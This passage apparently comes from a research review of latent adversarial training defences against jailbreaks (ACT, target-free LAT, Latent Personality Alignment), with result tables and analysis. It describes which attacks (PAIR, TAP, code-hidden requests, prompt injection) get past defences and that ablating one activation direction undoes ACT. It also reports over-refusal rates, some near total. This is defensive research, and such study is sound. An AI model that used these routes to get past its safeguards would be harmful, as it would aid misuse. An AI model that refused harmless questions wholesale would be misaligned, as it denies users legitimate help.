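The study didn't test LAT against PAIR, its adaptive attack. The undefended Llama model's safety score was 67.5 under the fixed attacks and 17.3 under PAIR, so LAT's near-perfect score on the fixed attacks is weak evidence of how it would have done under PAIR. Mild steering raised the PAIR score to 32.0. Screening the prompts with OpenAI's moderation service instead, a separate filter that leaves the model unchanged, raised it to 36.0. The filter beat mild steering under PAIR on all four models, so changing a model's activations wasn't the best protection available for a small loss of usefulness.

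### Consistency training on reasoning models

Many newer models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and attackers can try to manipulate that reasoning too. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) studies a defence for these models that works on hidden activations but starts from written jailbreaks. Irpan and others introduced the method in 2025 for models that don't reason at length.

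Activation consistency training (ACT) uses pairs of prompts, a plain harmful request *x* and a jailbreak version *x̃* of the same request. It trains the model to have the same activations for the jailbreak as the original model has for the plain request:

$$L=\sum_{\ell}\sum_{t}\big\|a_{\theta}(\tilde x)_{\ell,t}-a_{0}(x)_{\ell,t}\big\|^2$$

Here *a<sub>θ</sub>* stands for the activations of the model in training and *a*<sub>0</sub> for those of the original model. The sums run over every layer *ℓ* and over the token positions *t* that the two prompts share at the end. These positions usually hold about six formatting tokens, which close the user's message and open the model's turn.

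If the plain request produces the activation (3, 4) and the jailbreak produces (0.8, 5), the loss is 2.2² + 1² = 5.84, and training reduces it by pulling the second activation towards the first. ACT thus trains the model not to make the shift that a real jailbreak causes, whereas LAT adds an artificial shift and trains the model to refuse despite it.

For each model, Shah and colleagues used about 100 pairs, with jailbreaks from PAIR that had worked on the undefended model. They compared ACT with output training, which uses the same pairs but trains the model to respond to the jailbreak by reproducing the original model's full reasoning and answer to the plain request.

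Their adaptive attacker was a language model trained separately against each defended model, using reinforcement learning on 15 harmful behaviours. It then had 40 tries at each of 100 behaviours, including those 15. The attack columns give the percentage of behaviours on which at least one try succeeded, as judged by StrongREJECT.

| Model | Attack, no defence | Attack, output training | Attack, ACT | MMLU, no defence | MMLU, ACT |
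|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 36 | 14 | 60.9 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100 | 30 | 0 | 80.3 | 75.0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 88 | 57 | 33 | 69.6 | 66.9 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97 | 15.3 | 0 | 75.9 | 70.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94 | 1 | 1 | 83.1 | 75.2 |

These are strong results for so few examples, although MMLU scores fell by 2.7 to 7.9 points. The test doesn't measure how well ACT would work against a different attack style, because the attacker began from examples of PAIR jailbreaks and the defence had also trained on PAIR jailbreaks.

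ACT did worse in a second set of experiments on prompt injection, in which text that a model has to process contains hidden instructions. On one benchmark, fixed attacks succeeded against the ACT version of Qwen3-8B only 0.7% of the time. The success rate rose to 59.3% on the same benchmark when an attacker was trained against that model and had eight tries per example. A defence that has passed only tests with fixed attacks could be similarly vulnerable to a trained attacker.

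ACT's refusals didn't depend on the model's reasoning. When Shah and colleagues replaced that reasoning with the undefended model's arguments for complying, the ACT models still refused at least 98% of the time, while most of the models with output training complied. When they also supplied the first sentence of a harmful answer, the Qwen3-8B ACT model refused all 82 requests. This is probably because ACT acts on the tokens just before the reasoning begins.

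Someone with access to the activations can easily undo the defence. Subtracting a single direction restored most of the harmful answers on both Qwen models, though the effect was weaker or one-sided on the other three models. Some LAT models are similarly vulnerable to ablation.

No study has tested LAT and ACT against the same adaptive attack, so we don't know which is more robust. ACT shows that people needn't write many jailbreaks by hand to train on written ones, because an automated attack can produce a hundred of them. But the attack must first succeed on the undefended model, so ACT can start only from styles that some attacker has already found.

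### Languages, larger models and deployed systems

There is little evidence on other languages. When Chen and colleagues tested translated requests, targeted LAT lowered the harm score, but the undefended model's score was already too low to leave much room for improvement. The ReFAT model that answered in Italian shows that latent training in English can leave gaps in the defense.

*MULBERE* (2025) extends targeted LAT with a multilingual dataset. LAT in English and LAT in many languages both perturb activations, so any difference between them must come from the added languages. Measuring what the perturbations add would require a third model, trained on the same multilingual requests and refusals but without perturbations. Ordinary requests are easy to translate, but someone has to notice that translation is a problem before building a multilingual dataset.

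The usual tests would miss some failures in other languages. Under the HarmBench classifier's instructions, which Yi and colleagues reproduce, an answer counts as harmful only if it is in English or if English speakers could easily recognise it as harmful. The testers in the study by Li and colleagues were all native English speakers, so their result provides no evidence about conversations in other languages.

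No published work appears to have tested LAT on a model with more than about 14 billion parameters, or in a deployed product. Results from small models are a poor guide to how LAT would affect larger models or deployed products. With identical settings, LAT's side effects differed greatly even between Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which are nearly the same size.

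## Training against many latent directions at once

LAT blocked some attack styles absent from its training, such as scrambled spelling, but Xie and colleagues found that about half of requests hidden in programming tasks still got past it. In October 2026, Chen and colleagues attributed such gaps to a lack of variety in the perturbations. Their method, target-free LAT, searches for 64 perturbations at a time without aiming at any particular harmful answer, and rewards the attacker when they affect the model in different ways.

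### One perturbation and one kind of harmful answer

A jailbroken model can give harmful help by complying directly, playing a character, treating the request as hypothetical, writing a program or switching to another language. Chen and colleagues argue that existing training methods prepare a model for only a few of these forms. At each step, targeted LAT pushes the model towards one prepared harmful answer per request. ReFAT removes the refusal direction, after which the model tends to comply in the most direct way. DAT varies the prompts, but its perturbations still aim at a prepared answer. If they are right, the variety missing from the training prompts is also missing from the activations, and searching more thoroughly for the worst perturbation won't add it.

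This account simplifies the earlier methods, since a run of targeted LAT uses many perturbations. But they are all optimized toward plain harmful answers written by one model, so different perturbations could still lead to the same kind of answer.

Studies of the refusal direction give mixed support. The refusal cones that Wollschläger and colleagues found had up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, which favours training against several directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* describes other features that mainly affect a refusal's style, but also a shared core of features behind all kinds of refusal, which would favour training against a single direction. Both studies concern what makes a model refuse or stop refusing, whereas Chen and colleagues' claim is about what the model does after it stops refusing.

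### Searching for directions without a target

The search resembles one that Mack and Turner (2024) described in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*. They added a vector to an early layer and used gradients to find the vectors that most changed the activations at a later layer. They reasoned that a small vector with an unusually large effect later on probably acts on something the model uses. Random vectors of the same length typically only reworded the model's answer.

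Using a single harmful request, Mack and Turner found 32 perpendicular vectors for Qwen-14B-Chat. Most only reworded the refusal, but two made the model comply, and two made it treat the request as a question about a fantasy game. Mack and Turner hadn't designed the search to look for games, so it can find behaviour that a developer hasn't thought of.

The search also found backdoors in small models without knowing the triggers or the planted behaviour, although it missed a subtler one that made a model confuse addition with multiplication. A target-free attacker might therefore help with backdoors that nobody suspects, but Chen and colleagues tested only jailbreaks.

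Their training repeats four steps:

1. The program starts with 64 random directions, *v*<sub>1</sub> to *v*<sub>64</sub>, each of length 1.
2. It takes eight harmful requests and adds each direction, multiplied by a strength *λ*, to the residual stream at every token position of layer 10. It then measures how far the activations at layer 20 move, and averages this shift over the eight requests. The average shift for direction *k* is *c<sub>k</sub>*.
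3. Over ten gradient steps, it adjusts the directions so that the average shifts become larger and less alike.
4. It then makes 20 updates to the model's weights. These make refusals more likely on harmful requests while the directions are present, and keep the answers to harmless requests close to those of the original model.

The averaging in the second step favors directions that affect different requests in the same way. For example, if a direction shifts one request's activations by (3, 0) and another's by (−3, 0), the average shift is zero, but if it shifts both by (3, 0), the average shift is (3, 0).

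Like ReFAT, the method needs harmful requests and refusals but no harmful answers. Unlike ReFAT and targeted LAT, it also adds the directions while training on harmless requests. This trains the model to answer ordinary questions under perturbation, which may limit over-refusal however many directions there are.

### How the nuclear norm rewards variety

To score the directions, the program puts the 64 average shifts side by side as the columns of a matrix *C*. The attacker tries to maximise the matrix's nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values *σ<sub>i</sub>*:

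$$\|C\|_*=\sum_i\sigma_i$$

Two columns of length 1 show how this works. If they are perpendicular, both singular values are 1 and the norm is 2. If they are identical, the singular values are √2 and 0, and the norm is about 1.41. For columns with cosine similarity *ρ*, the norm is

$$\sqrt{1+\rho}+\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

At a similarity of 0.5 the value is 1.93, so the penalty for moderate overlap is small. A simpler measure, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, would be 1.41 in both cases and would reward only the size of the shifts.

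The nuclear norm also increases with the size of the shifts, so the attacker can trade some variety for strength. Two identical columns of length 1.5 have a norm of 2.12, while two perpendicular columns of length 1 have a norm of 2. This trade is much less favorable with more columns. For 64 columns of length 1, the norm is 64 if they are all perpendicular and 8 if they are identical, so identical shifts would have to be more than eight times as long to produce a higher norm.

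Chen and colleagues also prove that a gradient step taken directly on *C* tends to even out its singular values, because it raises every nonzero one by the same amount. They measure evenness by effective rank:

$$r_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\sigma_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}$$

If the singular values are 3 and 1, the effective rank is 16/10 = 1.6. A step that adds 1 to each raises the effective rank to 36/20 = 1.8. In training, however, the attacker can't change *C* directly, only the directions at layer 10. The layers in between determine what happens at layer 20, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the shifts will become more varied.

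### How varied the harmful answers became

To measure variety in the answers themselves, Chen and colleagues used semantic entropy. For each request, they collected the answers that the model gave under the different directions and grouped those with similar meanings. If *p<sub>m</sub>* is the share of answers in group *m*, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_m p_m\log p_m$$

It is 0 if all the answers mean roughly the same thing. Two groups of equal size give 0.69, four give 1.39, and two groups with a 90–10 split give 0.33.

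The following table shows one search with 64 directions. An answer counts as harmful if it scores above 0.3 on StrongREJECT, and the entropy covers only the harmful answers.

| Gradient steps taken | Effective rank of the shifts | Harmful answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.4 | 17% | 0.07 |
| 1 | 22.1 | 30% | 0.38 |
| 2 | 39.5 | 72% | 0.60 |
| 9 | 42.3 | 67% | 0.70 |

The random starting directions already caused very different shifts, with an effective rank close to the maximum of 64. The search made the shifts less varied overall, but strong enough to produce harmful answers. The increase in harmful answers probably explains part of the rise in semantic entropy, because the starting directions produced few harmful answers that could differ from one another.

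The final variety was also modest. Assuming natural logarithms, an entropy of 0.70 is about what two equally common groups would give, so the 64 directions produced roughly two kinds of harmful answer to a typical request. The grouping may miss differences in style, though. In the paper's examples, one direction produced program code, another Chinese text, another theatrical role play, and another direct compliance. Several of the programs contained no real instructions, and some of the Chinese answers still refused.

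### Results on three models

Chen and colleagues compared their method with targeted LAT, ReFAT, DeepRefusal and DAT under seven attacks. Three were GCG, AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer. A fourth was TAP, in which a language model writes and refines jailbreaks much as in PAIR. In a few-shot attack, a model wrote new jailbreaks after seeing examples. Another attack translated the requests, and the last, CodeChameleon, hid them in programming tasks.

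The results are average StrongREJECT scores, which are not the same as attack success rates. As Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) explain in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, the judge decides whether an answer is a refusal (*r* = 1) or not (*r* = 0), and rates how specific (*s*) and how convincing (*c*) it is, each from 1 to 5. The score is

$$z=(1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

The judging instructions in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) count an answer with no specific help as a refusal, which scores zero. An answer rated 3 for specificity and 4 for convincingness scores 0.625. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) reports that StrongREJECT did consistently well on two sets of answers. But averaging the scores loses information, because an average of 20 out of 100 could mean that a fifth of the answers were fully harmful or that most were slightly harmful.

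All scores in the table are out of 100, and lower is safer. Over-refusal is the percentage of harmless questions refused.

| Model and training | GCG | TAP | AutoDAN | GPTFuzzer | Few-shot | Translation | Code | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-7B**, unchanged | 49.9 | 34.3 | 38.8 | 25.7 | 18.3 | 15.8 | 23.3 | 5.6 |
| Targeted LAT | 6.9 | 17.7 | 6.9 | 7.6 | 5.8 | 6.4 | 19.9 | 21.5 |
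| ReFAT | 6.2 | 15.1 | 4.5 | 6.8 | 4.8 | 5.9 | 18.9 | 16.7 |
| DeepRefusal | 5.0 | 16.4 | 5.5 | 5.3 | 5.0 | 5.6 | 20.2 | 18.1 |
| DAT | 4.0 | 12.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 | 5.6 | 6.0 | 19.4 | 15.4 |
| Target-free LAT | 1.3 | 11.6 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| **Llama-3-8B**, unchanged | 29.8 | 21.2 | 3.0 | 11.4 | 12.2 | 10.0 | 22.3 | 10.0 |
| Targeted LAT | 4.5 | 7.8 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 6.8 | 4.2 | 19.2 | 38.4 |
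| ReFAT | 5.7 | 9.1 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 8.2 | 4.6 | 18.7 | 29.9 |
| DeepRefusal | 4.0 | 8.8 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 7.6 | 4.3 | 19.1 | 32.3 |
| DAT | 3.3 | 7.7 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 6.8 | 4.1 | 19.0 | 27.4 |
| Target-free LAT | 2.2 | 6.3 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 7.5 | 3.5 | 8.3 | 19.5 |
| **Mistral-7B**, unchanged | 63.3 | 65.5 | 74.7 | 51.3 | 40.6 | 34.5 | 25.9 | 1.2 |
| Targeted LAT | 9.7 | 19.3 | 7.4 | 9.6 | 9.1 | 11.3 | 22.8 | 4.7 |
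| ReFAT | 8.9 | 17.6 | 7.0 | 10.3 | 8.1 | 10.7 | 22.3 | 3.6 |
| DeepRefusal | 8.2 | 18.3 | 6.6 | 9.9 | 8.4 | 10.2 | 22.0 | 3.9 |
| DAT | 7.9 | 14.1 | 6.2 | 9.1 | 8.0 | 9.9 | 21.4 | 3.3 |
| Target-free LAT | 3.2 | 11.2 | 0.3 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 6.2 | 8.9 | 4.2 |

The methods differed most on the code-based attack. On Qwen, the four older methods lowered the attack's score only from 23.3 to between 18.9 and 20.2, while target-free LAT lowered it to 6.3. The pattern was the same on the other two models. The training data contained no code-based jailbreaks, so this is good evidence that the 64 directions covered an attack style the older perturbations missed.

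The DeepRefusal result is harder to reconcile with earlier work. DeepRefusal barely affected CodeChameleon here, but in Xie and colleagues' own tests on Llama-3 it almost completely blocked CodeAttack, a similar attack. The discrepancy could be due to differences between the two attacks or to Chen and colleagues retraining DeepRefusal themselves.

Translated prompts fit the diagnosis less well. On Mistral, where the undefended score of 34.5 left the most room for improvement, all four older methods lowered the score to between 9.9 and 11.3. These methods therefore helped against prompts in other languages despite training on one kind of harmful answer. This result needs some caution, because a translated prompt can get a low score without a refusal. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests with rarely used languages, a search for refusal phrases counted 96.0% of attacks as successful, but a judge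 following StrongREJECT's criteria counted only 2.7%. When they checked 50 answers from one model, 31 had just translated the request back into English.

Against TAP, the attack in the table closest to PAIR, target-free LAT scored only 1.1 to 2.8 points lower than DAT. TAP was also the most effective attack against target-free LAT on Qwen and Mistral. Target-free LAT's gains over DAT were smaller against rewritten prose than against code. On Llama-3, the code-based attack accounted for nearly three quarters of its total lead. Targeted LAT and DAT, however, both resisted the few-shot attack slightly better than target-free LAT did.

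The new method had little effect on general ability. Average accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by 2.6 percentage points for Qwen and 0.8 for the other two models. In direct comparisons of ordinary answers, the trained models won about 48% of the time, where 50% would mean no change.

### Over-refusal

The harmless questions came from *OR-Bench*, a benchmark by Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024). They had a language model write harmful requests and rewrite each as five harmless ones that still sounded suspicious. Three other models then voted on which were really harmless. The benchmark has 80,000 questions, including a harder subset of about 1,000 that several leading models refused.

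All five defences made Llama-3 refuse more of these harmless questions. It refused 10.0% without training, 38.4% with targeted LAT and 19.5% with target-free LAT, which was the lowest rate of the five defences. Target-free LAT also had the lowest rate on Qwen, but on Mistral its rate was the second highest, after targeted LAT. Across 32 models, Cui and colleagues found that models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones (rank correlation 0.89), so it is unusual for a method to improve on both.

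However, the variety of directions may not be the reason. Target-free LAT trained on 1,000 OR-Bench questions, which were separate from the test questions but made in the same way. Chen and colleagues gave all the methods the same base models and adapter settings, but do not say whether the other methods also trained on those questions. Perturbing the harmless examples could also have helped.

The rates probably don't come from the hard subset. Cui and colleagues found that the unmodified Llama-3-8B refused 69.3% of that subset, so a user with more difficult borderline questions might see far more refusals than the table suggests. The unmodified Llama-3's over-refusal rate and translation score are both 9.97, so one of them may be a copying error.

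### Number and variety of directions

Chen and colleagues claim that the variety of directions causes the improvement, and that their number matters less. To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-7B in four ways:

- on refusals with no perturbation;
- with one direction aimed at a fixed harmful answer, as in targeted LAT;
- with the 64 most dissimilar directions from a set of 512;
- with all 512 directions.

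The model trained without perturbations learned its training examples fastest but was the least robust. Training with one direction improved robustness somewhat, and training with 64 well-chosen directions improved it much more. Using all 512 gave no further improvement.

The experiment doesn't establish that variety caused the improvement from one direction to 64, because the number of directions also increased and the search no longer aimed at a fixed answer. It included no model trained with 64 similar directions, which would have kept the number the same while reducing the variety. It also didn't test 64 directions drawn at random from the 512, which might have worked as well as the most dissimilar ones.

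One of the two measures also gave an advantage to the models trained on many directions. It measured how likely a model was to refuse while each of the 512 directions was present, and the last two models had trained on some or all of those directions, while the other two had trained on none. StrongREJECT scores showed the same overall pattern.

A separate experiment on the strength *λ* suggests that varied perturbations help only while they still produce harmful answers. On Qwen, raising *λ* from 5 to 15 made the perturbed model's answers more harmful and more varied, and training against these perturbations made the model more robust. Above 15, the answers became still more varied but less harmful, robustness got slightly worse, and over-refusal rose.

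The best strength may also differ widely between models. Chen and colleagues used 15 for Qwen but 1.5 for Llama-3 and Mistral, and reported the effect of changing it only for Qwen. Robustness also depended on the number of requests in each search. It was best with eight, probably because directions found with fewer requests don't work on others, and directions that work on many more at once are hard to find.

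### Cost and the limits of added vectors

Chen and colleagues report that their method takes 0.012 seconds per perturbation, compared with 0.85 seconds for targeted LAT and 0.24 for ReFAT. But it always produces 64 perturbations together, which takes about 0.77 seconds, close to the time targeted LAT needs for one. The search is fast because the GPU processes the 64 perturbed copies in parallel, which uses about 64 times as much memory for activations.

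They also acknowledge a limit their method shares with other forms of LAT. Adding a vector moves the activations in a straight line from their current position, so the search covers only a local neighbourhood. Real jailbreaks may change activations in more complicated ways that no small set of these shifts can reproduce, as Mishra and colleagues' results with many-shot prompts also suggest.

As a remedy, Chen and colleagues suggest making the perturbations depend on the input. Targeted LAT already does this to some extent, because it can perturb each request and token position differently, whereas target-free LAT shares its 64 directions across a whole batch. A method could in principle combine the two by searching for several perturbations for each request, though this would take more computation.

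Chen and colleagues also didn't attack their models with prompts written by a diffusion model, so it is unknown whether training against 64 directions would protect a model against new phrasings in fluent prose as well as it did against code.

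## Training on personality statements instead of harmful requests

Target-free LAT doesn't need prepared harmful answers, but its attacker still perturbs harmful requests. In July 2026, *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, by Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues, introduced Latent Personality Alignment (LPA), which instead applies targeted LAT to short statements from a personality questionnaire. None of the training examples ask for harmful help, yet the trained models resisted several automated jailbreaks.

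### The statements and the attack

The statements come from the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a public collection of questionnaire items that psychologists use to measure personality. Merzouk and colleagues chose items about conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability. The main version of LPA uses 66 items, all describing undesirable traits, and trains the model to disagree with every one. "I leave my belongings around", for example, describes someone low in conscientiousness. It takes the place of the harmful request in targeted LAT:

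| | Targeted LAT | LPA |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A harmful request | "I leave my belongings around." |
| The attacker pushes towards | A harmful answer | "I agree with this statement." |
| The model learns to give | A refusal | "I do not agree with this statement." |

A system prompt tells the model that the statements are about its typical thoughts, feelings and behaviour. The attacker therefore looks for perturbations that make the model describe itself as careless, unkind or unstable, and the model learns to keep denying these traits. A few statements describe mistreating people, such as "I take advantage of others", but most are about untidiness, bad moods and unfinished work.

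A sentence in the system prompt also allowed the model to decline a question and gave the wording of a refusal. This could have taught the model to refuse, so Merzouk and colleagues retrained it without that sentence. Plain harmful requests then succeeded 4% of the time, which was within the normal variation between runs, so the sentence doesn't explain the results.

The attacker's settings are nearly the same as those Assogba and colleagues used for ordinary LAT. Unlike LAT, LPA has no loss term for harmless conversations. It limits the damage by training very briefly. Training Qwen3-8B takes only 30 steps, which run in minutes on one GPU. The LAT model in the comparison trained on 4,947 harmful requests, which is 75 times the number of examples LPA used, and on 165,297 harmless ones.

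### Results on three models

Merzouk and colleagues tuned LPA on Qwen3-8B and reused the settings on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They tested each model on plain HarmBench requests and five jailbreak methods. On Qwen, attack success rates fell to zero or nearly zero, and scores on MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA changed little. On Llama-3, LPA made the model about as robust to jailbreaks as LAT did, but somewhat less robust to plain requests.

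The comparison on Qwen gives LPA an advantage, because the researchers stopped training the LAT model when its general scores began to fall. This left it less robust than full training would have. They did not compare LPA with ordinary refusal training.

Mistral-7B had much weaker safety training to begin with. These are its attack success rates before and after eight steps of LPA, in percent:

| | Direct request | GCG | AutoDAN | AutoPrompt | PAIR | TAP |
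|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 79 | 78 | 81 | 74 | 73 | 68 |
| LPA | 33 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 25 | 17 |

The average reduction was 82%, and Mistral's MMLU score stayed at 61%. But plain requests still worked a third of the time, more often than any of the jailbreaks. LPA worked best against GCG, AutoPrompt and AutoDAN, which all add unusual text to a request, so it may have changed how the model responds to unusual prompts more than it improved how well the model recognizes harm.

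### An earlier version

A partly overlapping team had published a shorter account, *Latent Personality Alignment* (Le, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026), in May. Their 66 statements were a different mixture, in which 45 described good traits and 21 described bad ones, including malice and sycophancy. Their comparison includes CAT and a second Llama model. Attack success rates and GSM8K scores are in percent.

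| Model and training | Direct request | GCG | PAIR | TAP | GSM8K | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3-8B**, unchanged | 17 | 27 | 25 | 26 | 75.4 | 0.794 |
| LAT | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 45.8 | 0.763 |
| CAT | 1 | 1 | 26 | 19 | 67.7 | 0.686 |
| LPA | 5 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 73.7 | 0.734 |
| **Llama-2-7B**, unchanged | 3 | 40 | 15 | 21 | 24.4 | 0.632 |
| LAT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 7.7 | 0.189 |
| CAT | 9 | 16 | 37 | 34 | 22.4 | 0.555 |
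| LPA | 3 | 34 | 11 | 20 | 24.3 | 0.618 |

On Llama-3, LPA protected the model about as well as LAT and preserved far more of its mathematical ability, though LAT scored higher on MT-Bench. On Llama-2, LPA barely helped, but a more aggressively trained version reduced GCG's success rate to 16%.

The Llama-2 baselines look unusually weak. Sheshadri and colleagues reported an MT-Bench score of 0.586 for their LAT-trained Llama-2, three times the score in this table, and found that CAT made PAIR less successful, not more. LPA's advantage in usefulness on Llama-2 may therefore be due more to these particular baselines than to the methods.

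Le and colleagues also chose their final models by searching over datasets, system prompts and numbers of steps for the lowest attack success rate that kept the loss on MMLU within 2%. They therefore used harmful requests to select the models, but not to train them.

### What the perturbations add

Training on the same statements without an attacker would show how much of the protection comes from the perturbations. Neither team reports such a run. Such training may add little protection, since a safety-trained chat model probably already disagrees with "I insult people".

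The July study offers some indirect evidence. On Qwen, attack success fell steadily as Merzouk and colleagues raised the cap on the perturbations' length, with diminishing gains above 1; they used 6. Perturbing a single layer worked best between layers 8 and 16 and much less well at the embeddings or near the output. The perturbations therefore matter, and for this method, perturbing hidden layers adds protection that perturbing the embeddings alone does not. But the study gives no figure for a cap of zero, so we can't tell what share of the protection the statements would have given by themselves.

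Other work shows that personality training can affect refusals without a latent attacker. *Persona Cartography* (2026) describes small adapters that each strengthen or weaken one of five broad personality traits. On Llama-3.1-8B, the adapter for greater agreeableness made the model comply with fewer jailbreaks but refuse more harmless prompts. With an adapter for conscientiousness added, the model still complied with fewer jailbreaks and answered most harmless prompts. This training used long written descriptions of each trait and many sample conversations, so it can't serve as the missing control for training on 66 one-line statements.

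### Which statements work

Merzouk and colleagues varied the statements and the required answers on Qwen3-8B:

- positive statements only, with agreement as the right answer;
- positive and negative statements together, either all of them or a random set of the same size as the main one;
- the same traits with the right answers reversed, so that the model learns to claim the bad traits and deny the good ones;
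- the same statements with randomly shuffled answers;
- traits with no obvious link to safety, such as artistic interests and sociability;
- all 3,767 statements in the IPIP.

The models were compared at the point where plain harmful requests succeeded no more than 5% of the time. The version trained only on negative statements scored at least 19% higher than any other on a short form of MMLU. Positive and mixed statements gave similar protection but damaged general ability more.

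The reversed, shuffled and irrelevant versions could also reach low attack success rates, but only with severe damage to the model's abilities. If good character protected the model, training it to agree that it insults people should not make it safer. With enough training, perturbing almost any set of statements seems to stop the model from giving useful harmful answers, perhaps because it stops giving any useful answers. The choice of traits then mainly determines how much ability the model has left when that happens.

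Le and colleagues got a different result when they reversed the answers. Their Llama-3 model kept a good MT-Bench score, but TAP's success rate against it rose from 26% to 38%, while GCG's fell from 27% to 20%. The two results are compatible if the direction of the answers matters early in training and general damage to the model has a larger effect later. In that case, the traits do contribute something, but a low attack success rate alone is poor evidence of it.

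Merzouk and colleagues had not expected negative statements to work best. They suggest that rejecting a bad trait suppresses a fairly narrow direction in the activations, while affirming a good one constrains many directions that the model needs for other tasks. They say they have not tested this interpretation.

### Why traits might carry over to refusals

Merzouk and colleagues propose that a model's representations of personality share structure with those it uses to avoid harm. If so, making the personality representations stable under perturbation would restrict the changes that jailbreaks rely on. Le and colleagues describe a language model as a mixture of many personas. In their account, ordinary safety training makes a well-behaved persona more likely, and jailbreaks bring out a different one. Training the model to keep its good traits under perturbation should make the other personas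 harder to bring out.

Some evidence links personas to harmful compliance. In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave several models short personality descriptions and then sent them harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 41.4% of these requests unsafely when told to be low in conscientiousness, a higher rate than for any other single trait.

Their measurements of the activations fit the explanation less well. On the same model, the direction for conscientiousness pointed away from the refusal direction more than any other trait's did. Neuroticism, the opposite of emotional stability, was the only trait whose direction pointed towards refusal. When the researchers steered the model towards high conscientiousness and agreeableness, 81.8% of its answers were unsafe, compared with 3.8% when they described the same personality in the prompt. Personality and refusal appear to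 share structure in this model, but steering directly towards two of the traits that LPA favours would weaken refusals. LPA changes the weights instead of adding a fixed vector, so it may work differently, but shared structure alone doesn't explain why it should help.

Refusal can also change without much change in measured personality. In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) used reinforcement learning to make Qwen2.5-7B comply with harmful requests. The trained model complied almost completely, but its answers on standard Big Five personality questionnaires stayed close to the original model's. Its scores on questionnaires about manipulative and callous traits moved further. A model's self-reports are also an unreliable guide to its behaviour. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that expected links between self-reported traits and behaviour, such as between agreeableness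 and sycophancy, were weak or absent in language models.

### A general rise in refusal

A simpler explanation is that LPA makes models more inclined to say no. Every example in its main version has the same correct answer, a polite denial that begins much like a refusal, so the model could learn to give negative answers more readily without its character changing.

Research on refusal makes this plausible. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* includes a category of requests that treat the model as a person, which it declines by pointing out that it isn't one. The test set was balanced so that Llama-3-8B normally refused 50% of harmful requests and 50% of harmless ones. Steering the model along the direction for these refusals raised the rates to 88% and 85%. Denying that it "often feels blue" is arguably a related response, so training a model to do this might strengthen its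 refusals in general.

The results for positive statements suggest that practice at saying no isn't the whole explanation. A model trained only to agree also became more robust, though with more damage. A cleaner test would train a model to disagree with harmless statements unrelated to character.

Merzouk and colleagues used the hard subset of OR-Bench to test whether training had made the model refuse more in general. The unchanged Qwen3-8B refused 53% of these harmless questions, the LPA version 66% and the LAT version 99%. They concluded that a general rise in refusal could not explain LPA's robustness, because LPA blocked nearly all the harmful requests but added only 13 percentage points of over-refusal. They also write that LPA leaves most of the benchmark answerable, but the LPA version answered only about a third of it. The original answered 47%, so LPA reduced the number of harmless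 questions answered by more than a quarter.

These figures rule out indiscriminate refusal, but not a general increase in caution. Suppose a model gives each request a suspicion score from 0 to 10 and refuses anything above 8. The harmful requests it still answers score between 6 and 8, while the harmless questions it answers are spread evenly between 0 and 8. Lowering the limit to 6 would make it refuse all of those harmful requests and only a quarter of the harmless questions, even though it would be no better at telling them apart.

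The May results look much more like general refusal. On the same benchmark, Le and colleagues report that their LPA model refused 97.3% of the harmless questions and LAT 99.6%. Either model would be nearly useless to someone with legitimate questions on sensitive subjects, though they describe this as better calibration. Cui and colleagues had measured 69.3% for the unmodified Llama-3-8B, so if this test used that model, LPA made it refuse most of the questions it had previously answered. The later study gives over-refusal figures only for Qwen, so it is unclear whether the new choice of statements or the change of model made the difference.

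LPA's over-refusal may also come partly from the fixed wording of the right answer, which is a single sentence with no explanation. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared safety training that used one stock refusal sentence with training that used 15 different ones, keeping the explanations that followed the same. Models trained with varied sentences answered more of the harmless questions that sounded harmful, and models trained on the explanations alone answered even more. Varying LPA's sentence, or having the model explain why it disagrees, would be an easy way to test whether the wording causes some of the over-refusal.
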